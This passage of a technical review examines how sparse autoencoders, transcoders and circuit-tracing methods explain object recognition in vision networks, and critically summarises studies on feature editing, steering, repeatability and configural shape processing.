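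A different test did include neurons. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for units in DINOv2 that respond to a complete category of ImageNet classes. For each unit, they find the narrowest category that contains every class on which the unit is active, and compute

coverage = classes on which the unit is active / all ImageNet classes in that category.

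A unit that is active on grey whales and killer whales, the only two whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. One that is active on grey whales and trombones has a coverage close to 0, because the narrowest category containing both is enormous. Across all 40 layers, the counts were:

| Units | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 |
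| Neurons | 61,440 | 0 |

The team tested eight times as many SAE features as neurons, but at the same pass rate, about 60 neurons would have passed. Features active on only one class inflate such counts because they also have a coverage of 1. However, layer 36 alone had 90 features that covered several classes perfectly, including features for woodwind instruments and for warships.

This is good evidence that the SAE found something that random vectors don't capture. It is weaker evidence against neurons, because the neurons tested are coordinates of the class token's residual stream, and those coordinates have no special role. If they passed at the same rate as random vectors, we would expect fewer than one to pass, so a count of zero is consistent with arbitrary axes. The test also covers only kinds of objects, not their parts, and only about one SAE feature in a thousand passed it.

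### Editing a feature

A feature may respond correctly to an image and still have no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, Stevens and colleagues change one feature and leave the rest of the activation vector alone. They encode the vector x, compute the reconstruction x̂ and keep the error e = x − x̂. Then they change the feature's activation from f to f′, decode the result and add e back. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which gives

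x′ = x + (f′ − f)d,

where d is the feature's direction. Reducing a wheel feature from 2 to 0, for example, subtracts 2d from the vector. If they didn't add the error back, a change in the output might come from poor reconstruction instead of the edit.

They tried this on bird photographs with an SAE for the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers and a linear classifier for the 200 species in CUB. The classifier was right 79.9% of the time. Reducing a single feature changed some predictions in a sensible way:

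| Photograph | Feature reduced | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

Each new species resembles the original but lacks the trait in question. Random damage to the activation vector would be unlikely to produce errors with this pattern.

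A second set of edits tested where the effect occurred. The team trained a linear classifier to label every patch of a scene from DINOv2's activations, then suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches. The classifier relabeled the sand patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels elsewhere hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the labels for the cars in a street scene, but also the label for a van, so "car" was too narrow a description of the feature.

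Stevens and colleagues chose these examples and didn't report how often an edit has the predicted effect across a random sample of features, or how often an equally large edit to an unrelated feature would have the same effect.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the dictionary divides up the activation vector as the network does. Suppose again that a network represents wheels as (1, 0) and windows as (0, 1), and that an SAE has learned a composite car entry with direction (0.707, 0.707). Setting this entry to zero on a car patch removes the wheel and the window together. The network would then probably stop recognising the car, and the researcher would conclude that it has a car feature, although it represents only the two parts. The edit shows that the network depends on information in this direction. Showing that the network uses the composite as a unit would require comparing this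 edit with separate edits to the wheel and the window, or examining the weights applied to the vector.

### When an edit changes almost nothing

An experiment on aircraft had a much less encouraging result. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on its last layer. He picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 patches that activated it most and tried both blurring the 3 × 3 block of patches around the top one and setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image.

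| Change | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the feature's top patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur around a random patch | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Feature set to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The features therefore marked image regions that the network depended on, but removing the features themselves had almost no effect. Someone who only blurred the image could easily have concluded that the network relied on the landing gear feature.

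The two changes aren't equivalent. A 3 × 3 block covers up to 18% of this network's 7 × 7 grid, and the blur destroys everything in it, including details that other features represent. An airliner also has many distinctive parts, so the network may keep the right answer after losing one. Sharma thinks the evidence is spread over several features and positions, and suggests removing groups of related features together. The SAE could also cause this spread. If it splits landing gear into ten entries, removing one leaves most of the landing gear's representation in place.

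The experiment covered only eight hand-picked features in one network, so it can't establish how common such weak effects are, but it does show why the successful edits to birds shouldn't be taken as typical. Differences in the tasks and the size of the edits may partly explain the contrast. A single patch of colour can separate two similar birds, and Stevens and colleagues' interface lets users raise or lower an activation, while Sharma only set features to zero.

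### The cause of an activation can be elsewhere in the image

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. But in a vision transformer, attention moves information between patches, so a feature can be active in one patch because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, work backwards from a feature's activation through the sparse autoencoder and the network, dividing the activation among the image patches according to their contributions.

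In one photograph, a CLIP feature was most active on an empty area of the background, but tracing that activity led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues call this the "despair" feature because it is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature was better described as "roaring face" than as an open-mouth detector, because it also depended on the eyes and nose.

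Such a trace is an estimate, so the team tested it by inserting patches of the original image into a blank one, starting with those the trace ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. They then repeated the test with the patches ordered by the feature's own activation on each. The activation recovered much faster with the trace's order. Even for features whose activation was in the expected place, the trace's order had a slight advantage.

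The team also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and noted those whose strongest activations were in a different place from what caused them. Few appeared before layer 9, and all of those were active only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Classifying features this way involves judgment, but the rise in later layers is to be expected as attention mixes information from the whole image.

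For most features, then, researchers can find roughly the right part of the picture by inspecting the active patches, as they usually do. The exceptions are a problem for explaining object recognition because they include features for abstract combinations, such as a knight in armour. These could be among the features that combine parts, but a researcher who looked only at the active patches might dismiss them as meaningless.

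### Descriptions obtained by steering

Top images can also mislead because of what usually surrounds a feature. If a feature responds to thin branches, its top images may all contain birds, and the bird is what most people would mention. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by not using photographs. They work with models that combine an image network and a language model:

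1. Give the image network a plain white image.
2. Add the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation vectors at every position in one layer.
3. Ask the language model to describe what is in the image.

The language model then describes the branches even though the image is blank. Random directions of the same length give much worse descriptions, so the content comes from the feature.

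To judge a description, the team generated new pictures from it and checked whether they activated the feature more than random ImageNet photographs did. The score is the probability that a generated picture has the higher activation, so 0.5 means the description is useless. The table compares steering with descriptions from the five top images, where a heatmap marked the active regions, and with a combination of the two:

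| Description based on | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worse than the usual method, but it contributed something that the top images didn't. Its results improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion weights. Descriptions were usually better when steering and the top images produced similar ones, so agreement between the two is a useful check.

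The team examined the 300 features whose two descriptions differed most in how well they located the active region. For InternVL3, the top-image method described 125 of these features as animals, while steering described them as part of the background. Because the team selected the features for their disagreement, this count doesn't estimate how often such errors occur in general. Hiding everything outside the active patches reduced the number of these errors to 19, whereas adding steering to the heatmaps reduced it only to 117.

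Top images and steering can also give different but correct descriptions of the same feature, because top images show what activates the feature, while steering shows how its direction affects the later layers and the language model.

### Agreement between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activation vectors can produce different dictionaries. If a feature appears in only one of them, it is hard to argue that the network contains it. But a run could also miss a genuine feature, so a feature's absence from one dictionary doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

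Some of the clearest figures come from language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski's million-entry transcoders shared only a small fraction of their entries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found much more agreement between SAEs of different sizes for two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

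Peng and colleagues explain this with the theory that the model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. The theory could also help explain the low agreement between the million-entry transcoders, since dictionaries that large have many entries for rare things, and training provides few examples of each. It predicts that general features lost through splitting should return in still larger dictionaries, and the team found some cases of this.

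The theory relies on features occurring in varied combinations, and the parts of objects often don't. Suppose that a vision network represents wheels as (1, 0) and windows as (0, 1), but that the training images show only wheelbarrows and cars. Two TopK runs, each with two entries that can both be active, could produce these dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Wheelbarrow (1, 0) | Car (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
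| Wheel, window | wheel 1 | wheel 0.707 + window 0.707 |
| Wheel, car | wheel 1 | car 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every patch exactly, so their loss is the same and the starting weights determine which one a run finds. Photographs of houses would remove this ambiguity, because the dictionary with the car entry can't produce a window alone, (0, 1), without a negative activation. More varied images may therefore improve repeatability more than a better training method would.

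### Tying directions to the data

For vision, the best-known attempt to make dictionaries repeatable is *Archetypal SAE*, by Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2025). They reported that ordinary SAEs for large vision networks can learn very different dictionaries from similar data. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere. Their method requires each one to be a weighted average of real activation vectors,

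d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. A relaxed version lets a direction depart slightly from such an average, which improves reconstruction. Fel and Lubana's team found that the constraint made dictionaries much more stable, and Fel and colleagues later used it for the DINOv2 dictionary that led them to propose regions instead of directions.

The example with wheelbarrows and cars shows why this works. The averages of (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) all lie on the line between them. The window direction, (0, 1), isn't on that line, so the constraint rules it out. The only two directions on the line that can rebuild both patches are the endpoints, wheel and car, so every successful run will find them.

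But if the network represents wheels and windows, this dictionary is wrong. No image shows a window without a wheel, so the constraint excludes the window direction and makes the runs agree by ruling out the correct dictionary. If some images showed houses, the constraint would allow the window direction. Agreement between runs can come from the method as well as from the network. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same answer every time, but it forces its directions to be at right angles whether or not the network's features are.

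Fel and Lubana's team therefore also tested whether the entries in their dictionaries correspond to the objects in an image. According to Klotz and colleagues, the test uses collages of distinct objects, so the researcher knows exactly what each image contains. A dictionary does well if every kind of object has an entry that is active when the object is present. Placing the objects at random helps because objects that usually occur together in photographs can then appear apart.

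Klotz and colleagues object that collages are visually simple, which may make them a poor test for large dictionaries. The test also concerns whole objects, so a dictionary with one entry for "car" and none for wheels or windows could get a perfect score. Success therefore doesn't show that the dictionary would reveal how the network combines parts into a representation of a car.

### Useful without being unique

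One possible reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Two dictionaries might divide "striped breast" among different entries, while each dictionary's group of entries as a whole responds to the same edits. Comparing the dictionaries entry by entry would then exaggerate how much they differ, and comparing groups would be fairer.

This is a good defence for some purposes. Any dictionary that helps to find photographs with stripes, or to stop a classifier from relying on the background, is good enough for that task. The defence is less convincing when the aim is to explain how the network works. In the example above, one dictionary implies that the network combines a wheel and a window to recognise a car, and the other implies that it already has a single car feature at this layer. Both rebuild the activation vectors perfectly, but at most one of them describes what the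 network's weights do next.

### Neurons in different networks

Neurons avoid part of this problem, because everyone who studies the same copy of a network finds the same neurons. But those neurons could still be accidents of training. Retraining the network from different random weights might produce a neuron that responds to cars and dogs instead of cars and cats, or might spread the car feature over three neurons.

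The evidence is mixed. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several networks, which suggests that some neurons recur. But Bau and colleagues found that AlexNet with batch normalisation performed just as well as AlexNet without it, despite having far fewer concept detectors.

If two networks have the same features but combine them differently in their neurons, the neurons won't match one to one, but the features in good dictionaries should. Dictionary features could therefore be less repeatable than neurons within one network but more repeatable across networks. One could test this by training several copies of a vision network and several dictionaries on each copy, then comparing neurons and dictionary features using the same measure. Differences between dictionaries trained on the same copy would come from dictionary training, and any additional differences across copies would come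 from the networks.

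## Tracing how parts lead to an object label

A dictionary for one layer can show that a network represents wheels, and a dictionary for a later layer can show that it represents cars, but neither shows whether the network uses the wheel feature to recognize cars. To find out, researchers link features in successive layers into a circuit that ends at a label. For each link, they need to know whether the earlier feature causes the later one. A wheel feature can be active on the same photographs as a later car feature without causing it. The wheel feature is a cause if changing it alone changes the car feature.

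### Transcoders

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP and another on the vectors leaving it. The first has an entry for wheels and the second has an entry for cars. To measure how the wheel entry affects the car entry, the researcher has to trace the effect through the MLP. The MLP's response to the wheel entry depends on everything else in the input vector, so a link found in one photograph may not hold in another.

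A transcoder takes the MLP's place. It reads the vector x that enters the MLP and learns to produce what the MLP would have produced. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, use this version:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖²

An SAE has almost the same parts, but its loss compares the output with x itself. In a transcoder, an entry's encoder direction determines what activates it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. Ding and colleagues prefer transcoders for tracing circuits because both directions stay the same for every image.

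The drawback is that a transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the first, and it could produce the right outputs by different steps. A circuit traced through it would then describe how the transcoder works rather than how the original network does.

### The contribution of one feature to another

The vector that reaches a later transcoder is a sum of everything that earlier steps have written to the residual stream. The dot product of a sum with a direction is the sum of the separate dot products. A later feature's reading therefore splits into one term for each earlier feature, plus terms for everything else in the stream:

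contribution of s to t = a_s × (d_s · e_t),

where a_s is the earlier feature's activation, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the later feature's encoder direction. The activation changes from image to image, while the dot product is fixed once training ends.

The formula involves two simplifications. Before the MLP, the network rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, but researchers treat this amount as constant for a given image. With TopK, the formula explains how high a feature's reading is, but not whether it is among the k highest. A car feature can be set to zero because other features have become stronger, even if the car's wheels and windows haven't changed.

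So far, the formula covers only what stays at one position. A wheel feature on one patch can reach the class token only through attention. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, include these routes by inserting a matrix J between the two directions:

contribution of s to t = a_s × (d_sᵀ J e_t).

J summarises the routes from the earlier feature's position to the later one's, with all attention weights fixed at their values for that input. For a single attention head, J is the attention weight multiplied by the head's fixed matrix. In a made-up example, if the wheel feature has an activation of 2.0, the class token gives the wheel's patch an attention weight of 0.25, and the dot product after applying the head's matrix is 0.4, the contribution is 2.0 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2.

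Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why the class token attended to that patch. If the wheel attracted the attention, part of its influence is missing from the result. Yang and colleagues also add a node for the transcoder's error, MLP(x) − TC(x), so the contributions still add up. They traced the language-model part of Gemma 3, which receives images from a separate vision network, so their circuits aren't evidence about vision networks. But in tasks such as arithmetic with pictures of numbers, they found it hard to distinguish features that carry out a computation from features that represent its result, and that difficulty applies here too.

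### A car feature that needs two parts

Contributions to a feature need careful interpretation when the feature has a threshold. In an invented example, a car feature has a bias of −1.0 and a ReLU. The wheel feature has an activation of 2.0 and the window feature 1.5, and each has a dot product of 0.4 with the car feature. The wheel contributes 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the window 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

| Photograph | Wheel | Window | Sum with bias | Car feature |
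|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and window | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wheel only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Window only | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Ablating the wheel lowers the car feature from 0.4 to 0, so a researcher will credit the wheel with the whole effect. Ablating the window instead gives the same result, so the window gets full credit too. Together the two effects add up to 0.8, twice the car feature's activation. The contributions don't add up to the activation either, since they total 1.4 before the bias.

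To find out that the car feature needs both parts, the researcher has to compare removing each part with removing both. Removing both lowers the car feature by 0.4, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. If the bias were zero, the effects would add up, so removing the wheel would lower the feature by 0.8, removing the window by 0.6, and removing both by 1.4. If either part alone were enough for the label, removing one would change little and removing both would change a lot. This pattern could explain why Sharma found almost no effect when he ablated single aircraft features.

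### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes the earliest of three attempts to trace such circuits through a whole vision transformer. Its residual replacement model uses SAEs on the residual stream after each layer, rather than transcoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders whose entries can write to several layers. Ding and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. All the networks are base-sized, with 768 coordinates in the residual stream.

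| Study | Networks | Dictionary entries per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | ImageNet classifier, DINOv2, CLIP | Varies by layer | Varies by layer |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP, with two patch sizes | 12,288 | 128 in the TopK versions |
| Ding and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | 49,152 | 1,024 |

For the residual replacement model, the team chose the number of dictionary entries and the number of active entries separately for each layer, so that the SAE left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers mostly needed more entries or more active ones.

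To link the layers, the team averages each feature's activation over all tokens and estimates the importance of a link as

effect of d on the class score × effect of u on d × (u − median of u),

where u is the earlier feature and d the later one. The first two factors are gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. Starting at the last layer, the team keeps the features that matter most to the class score, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer.

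Gradient estimates can be wrong near a threshold. In the car example, suppose that raising the car feature by 1 raises the score for "car" by 3, and that the wheel's median activation is 0. The estimated effect of the wheel on the score is 3 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.4. But removing the wheel lowers the car feature by only 0.4, which lowers the score by 1.2.

The team therefore tested its circuits by setting every feature outside the circuit to its median. The test uses the faithfulness score described earlier for circuits in language models, where 100% means that the circuit alone preserves the class score. The team averaged this score over circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so even a random circuit scores well above zero. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the averages were:

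| Circuit made of | ImageNet classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Of the three studies, only this one used neurons as a baseline, and features clearly outperformed them. However, the neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. The method of estimating effects also made a large difference. Correcting for noisy gradients raised the ImageNet classifier's scores from 26.3% to 61.4% for neurons and from 74.2% to 94.1% for features. In language models, a better estimate closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. In this study, the correction narrowed the gap for the ImageNet classifier but widened it for DINOv2 and CLIP.

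A circuit can include each SAE's reconstruction error as a node, although nobody knows what such a node represents. Named features may therefore explain less than 94.1% of the class score, even if the circuit's faithfulness is 94.1%.

### Wheels, containers and graffiti

Many of the circuits end with features for recognisable parts. For a photograph of a freight car, the three main inputs to the "freight car" feature in the last layer are features for a wheel, a container and graffiti. In a teapot circuit, features for the handle and the body lead to the label. In a circuit for a tabby cat, features for whiskers and an eye contribute to a feature for a cat's face in the next layer, which joins features for stripes and fur. A goose circuit in DINOv2 includes features for the neck, cheek, body and beak.

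These circuits look like the car detector in InceptionV1, but the evidence for them is less direct. Olah and colleagues read InceptionV1's connections from its weights, whereas these links are estimated across attention and an MLP, and the estimates don't explain what either does. Averaging over tokens also removes any information about where the parts are.

The residual replacement model paper did ablate the graffiti feature. Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet, so the network had learned to treat it as evidence for that label. The paper also ablated one misleading feature for each of six other classes, such as eucalyptus for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds. It then measured how well the network's scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average rose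 from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that searches all the training images of each class reached 0.917.

This is good evidence that graffiti affects the label "freight car". The wheel and the container, which are the actual parts, weren't tested the same way. Their links to the label are estimated from gradients, so the circuit shows that they precede the freight car feature and probably contribute to it, but not whether the network needs both.

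There is some causal evidence about the links in general. In the ImageNet classifier, ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its features in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. These figures are averages over circuit sizes. Each ablation removes all the selected features in a layer together, so it can't show how the wheel and the container combine.

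The most detailed example is a circuit for Granny Smith apples. Green features dominate the first six layers, round shapes appear in the seventh, round fruits in the ninth, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in the tenth. This last step matters most for combining parts or properties, but it is also where the explanation is weakest. The team found that the error node, which represents contributions the circuit's named features don't capture, seems to play a significant role in this step alongside the green and round inputs.

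Much of the rest of that circuit may carry features forward rather than compute new ones. In most pairs of neighbouring layers, the strongest link joined two features with very similar directions. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers write, so a chain of six green features could be a single signal represented in six dictionaries. One step between early layers looked more like composition. Two features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the direction of a later one, and their sum had a similarity of 0.62.

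### Cross-layer transcoders

Chains of near-copies also occur with ordinary transcoders. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the wheel signal, each layer's dictionary needs its own wheel entry. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Chatzoudis and colleagues define the reconstruction of layer j's MLP output as

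ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢ W(i→j), summed over all layers i up to j,

where zᵢ holds the active entries of layer i, and W(i→j) holds the directions that they write to layer j. A network with 12 layers therefore needs 78 sets of decoder directions.

A single wheel entry could then replace a whole chain, which would make circuits shorter but could also hide a real step. Suppose the network detects a car in layer 5 and uses this result in layer 6. The transcoder could rebuild layer 6's output directly from wheel and window entries in layer 4, since its training rewards only the right output. The circuit would omit the car feature that the network had computed.

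Chatzoudis and colleagues tested whether their transcoders could replace the MLPs while CLIP classified images. The transcoders rebuilt the MLP outputs well, with most versions explaining about 89% to 95% of the variance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the version of CLIP with 32 × 32 patches gave these results:

| MLPs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42% |
| All 12, for the class token only | 80.86% |
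| Last two, for all tokens | 80.58% |
| Last five, for all tokens | 80.44% |
| All 12, for all tokens | 68.90% |

Errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they accumulate. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better in the last test, at 70.10%. CLIP's accuracy fell less with smaller patches, from 84.34% to 80.94%.

Replacing CLIP's MLPs with transcoders works best when only the class token goes through the transcoders, but this helps least with tracing parts, because CLIP's own MLPs still process every patch, and the patches show the wheels and windows. Individual predictions can also change even when accuracy does not. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, replacing all the MLPs for the class token changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points but changed 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing them for the patches changed 35.2% of the predictions.

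The study gives each layer one score by adding up the contributions of all its entries, so it doesn't trace any part to any object. For patches, most of each MLP's reconstructed output came from entries in the same layer, while for the class token it came from many layers. The team checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP's output, which lowered accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. These results show which layers matter to one MLP's output, but not whether a wheel entry in one layer causes, or even precedes, a car entry in another.

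Chatzoudis and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, but not with the MLPs' own neurons. Their results are most useful as a warning about circuits in early layers, where replacing the MLPs on patch tokens does the most damage.

### From fire to anger

Ding and colleagues do trace individual features, but their labels are abstract concepts, not objects. They ask how a network recognises "angry" in an icon that shows a face, fire and pinkish colours. Using one thing to stand for something related, such as fire for anger, is called metonymy. The team collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of them. They separately analysed the icons that include the concept's name in writing.

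CLIP ranked the correct concept first for 74.3% of the images. With all 12 MLPs replaced by transcoders, it did so for 72.9%, and the top-ranked concept stayed the same for 90.2% of the images. The transcoders explained 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs and 98.0% in DINOv2's. They imitated the MLPs much more closely than the cross-layer transcoders did when those replaced every MLP for all tokens, although the images, dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries differed.

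For each image, the team starts with 1 unit of credit at the label and works backwards. At each step, they divide each feature's credit among earlier features in proportion to their positive contributions. In the car example, the wheel would get 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the car feature's credit, and the window would get 43%. The shares would be the same if the car feature had no threshold, so they can't show whether that feature needs both parts. Following only positive contributions also leaves out evidence against a label, such as the negative weights in InceptionV1's car detector.

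Features for colours, shapes and textures received most of the credit throughout the network, though the share for objects, written text and abstract ideas rose gradually with depth. CLIP had a separate route for icons with writing. For the concept "bang", for example, one path ran from black strokes through a lettering feature to the label. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which makes sense because DINOv2 is trained without text.

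The order shows only that features for concrete things precede the abstract label. The names of the features are also less certain than they appear in the circuits. GPT-5-nano, a language model that can read images, listed what each icon contained. The team then named each feature after the listed contents that correlated with its activation, and removed any name that didn't apply to the icon being examined. For example, a polysemantic feature that responds to both red things and circles would appear as "red" on a red icon without a circle. Removing names makes a single circuit easier to read but hides the ambiguity that dictionaries are supposed to remove.

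Annotators reviewed a sample of 300 strong links between concrete things and abstract labels. They found a specific relation in 74.6% of the cases on which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs. They counted 45.6% of the real links as metonymy. These judgments concern the names of the features, so they don't show that a fire feature causes the network to output "angry".

Ding and colleagues tested for causation by adding random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. Their strongest noise reduced the probability of the right concept to between about a quarter and a thirtieth of its original value, depending on how many paths they disturbed. The same noise on an equal number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1%.

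The circuit's features therefore matter to the label. But about 95% of a dictionary's entries are inactive on an average icon, so most of the random features were probably inactive. Equally active features from outside the circuit would have been a stricter control. The test also disturbs whole groups of paths, so changing only the fire feature, only the face feature, and then both would show more about how the network combines them.

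### How sparse a circuit is with 1,024 active entries

An average circuit in the CLIP experiment contains only 162 features, but this explanation is less compact than it seems because the features come from dictionaries in which 1,024 entries are active for every token. Those active entries are sparse compared with the dictionary, making up 2% of its 49,152 entries, but not compared with the network. They outnumber the 768 coordinates of the vectors that the transcoder rebuilds, and there are a third as many of them as there are neurons in the MLP it replaces, which has 3,072.

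When more directions are active than the output has dimensions, many different sets of activations for those directions produce exactly the same output. If 1,024 active directions span a 768-dimensional space, there are 256 independent ways to change the activations without changing the output. The encoder computes only one of these sets, and a close match to the MLP's output is not evidence that this set is the one that describes the network.

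Ding and colleagues also tested how much the 162 features leave out by keeping a circuit's features and disrupting all the others with noise. The score for the right concept was then about as low as with a random circuit of the same size, so the circuit alone doesn't explain the label.

They next restored the other features, starting with the most active. With 3% restored, the score reached 50% of its normal value, and with 4% it reached 98%. How small this addition is depends on what the percentage refers to:

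| If 4% is a share of | Features restored |
|---|---|
| All features outside the circuit | About 23,600 |
| The features active on an average image | About 1,200 |

An average image activates only about 29,500 of the 589,824 features across all 12 layers, so on the first reading the circuit would need most of the active features. On the second reading, the addition is still about seven times the size of the circuit.

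In the opposite test, the team disrupted the circuit's 162 features and restored everything outside it, and the score stayed low. This suggests that the features are necessary, although noise this strong may do damage beyond removing information. The circuit is best described as a set of important features that depends on a much larger background, which nobody has explained.

### MLP neurons as a baseline

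The contribution formula doesn't require a dictionary. Each neuron in an MLP's hidden layer has input weights and output weights, which play the same roles as a transcoder entry's encoder and decoder directions. A researcher could trace a circuit through the original network by multiplying each neuron's activation by the dot product of its output weights with a later neuron's input weights. This would require no imitation of the MLP and no error node, though many of the neurons might be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits in language models show that this can work.

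None of the three vision studies made this comparison. Ding and colleagues compared their circuits with random features, and the residual replacement model's tests seem to have used the weaker kind of neuron. The comparison matters more for tracing circuits than for naming features, because circuits depend on how an MLP's output responds to changes in its input. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on language models, transcoders reproduced these responses poorly, and nearly all the agreement came from entries that copied neurons. If the same is true in vision, a transcoder could rebuild an MLP's output accurately while giving the wrong weight to the link between a wheel and a car.

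A direct test could use photographs of cars with visible wheels and windows. A researcher would find the features that respond to each part, and separately the groups of neurons that do, then ablate the units for wheels, the units for windows, and both together. The effects on the label "car" would show whether the network adds the evidence from the two parts, requires both, or requires only one, no matter which. Repeating the test in the original network, without the transcoder, would show whether the result holds for the network itself or only for the transcoder's approximation of it.

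## Whether a list of parts explains recognition of the whole

A good dictionary would list the features active in a photograph of a car, such as wheels, windows and bodywork. The list could be correct and still not explain why the network recognises a car. The parts may have to be in the right places, as they do for the car neuron in InceptionV1. If the photograph shows two cars, the network may have to match each car's wheels with its windows. The effect of a wheel may also depend on whether there is a window.

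### The same pieces in two arrangements

One can test whether networks use arrangement by changing it while keeping the pieces the same. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Telling them apart requires configural information, which depends on how parts are arranged as well as on which parts are present.

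The team made the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step, the model estimated the noise twice, once with the pieces in the first arrangement and a prompt for a wolf, and once with the pieces rearranged and a prompt for an elephant. The team rearranged the second estimate to match the first arrangement and used the sum of the two estimates for that step, so the finished picture has to suit both prompts.

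A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both objects correctly, out of nine categories. Guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, including these:

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
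| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | not given | 16.67% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |

The best networks came close to the human score. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, did more than three times as well as the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, although the two have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy. Training therefore matters a great deal. However, training methods that make a network prefer shape to texture hardly raised the score. (The scores in the table are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that there were 72 pairs. If so, each pair is worth about 1.4 points and small differences mean little.)

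BagNets resemble ResNets, but each of their units responds to a window at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. BagNet-33 still classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, which means that many of the photographs must be recognisable from small details, wherever those details appear. A list of local features could therefore come close to fully explaining how a network like this recognises images.

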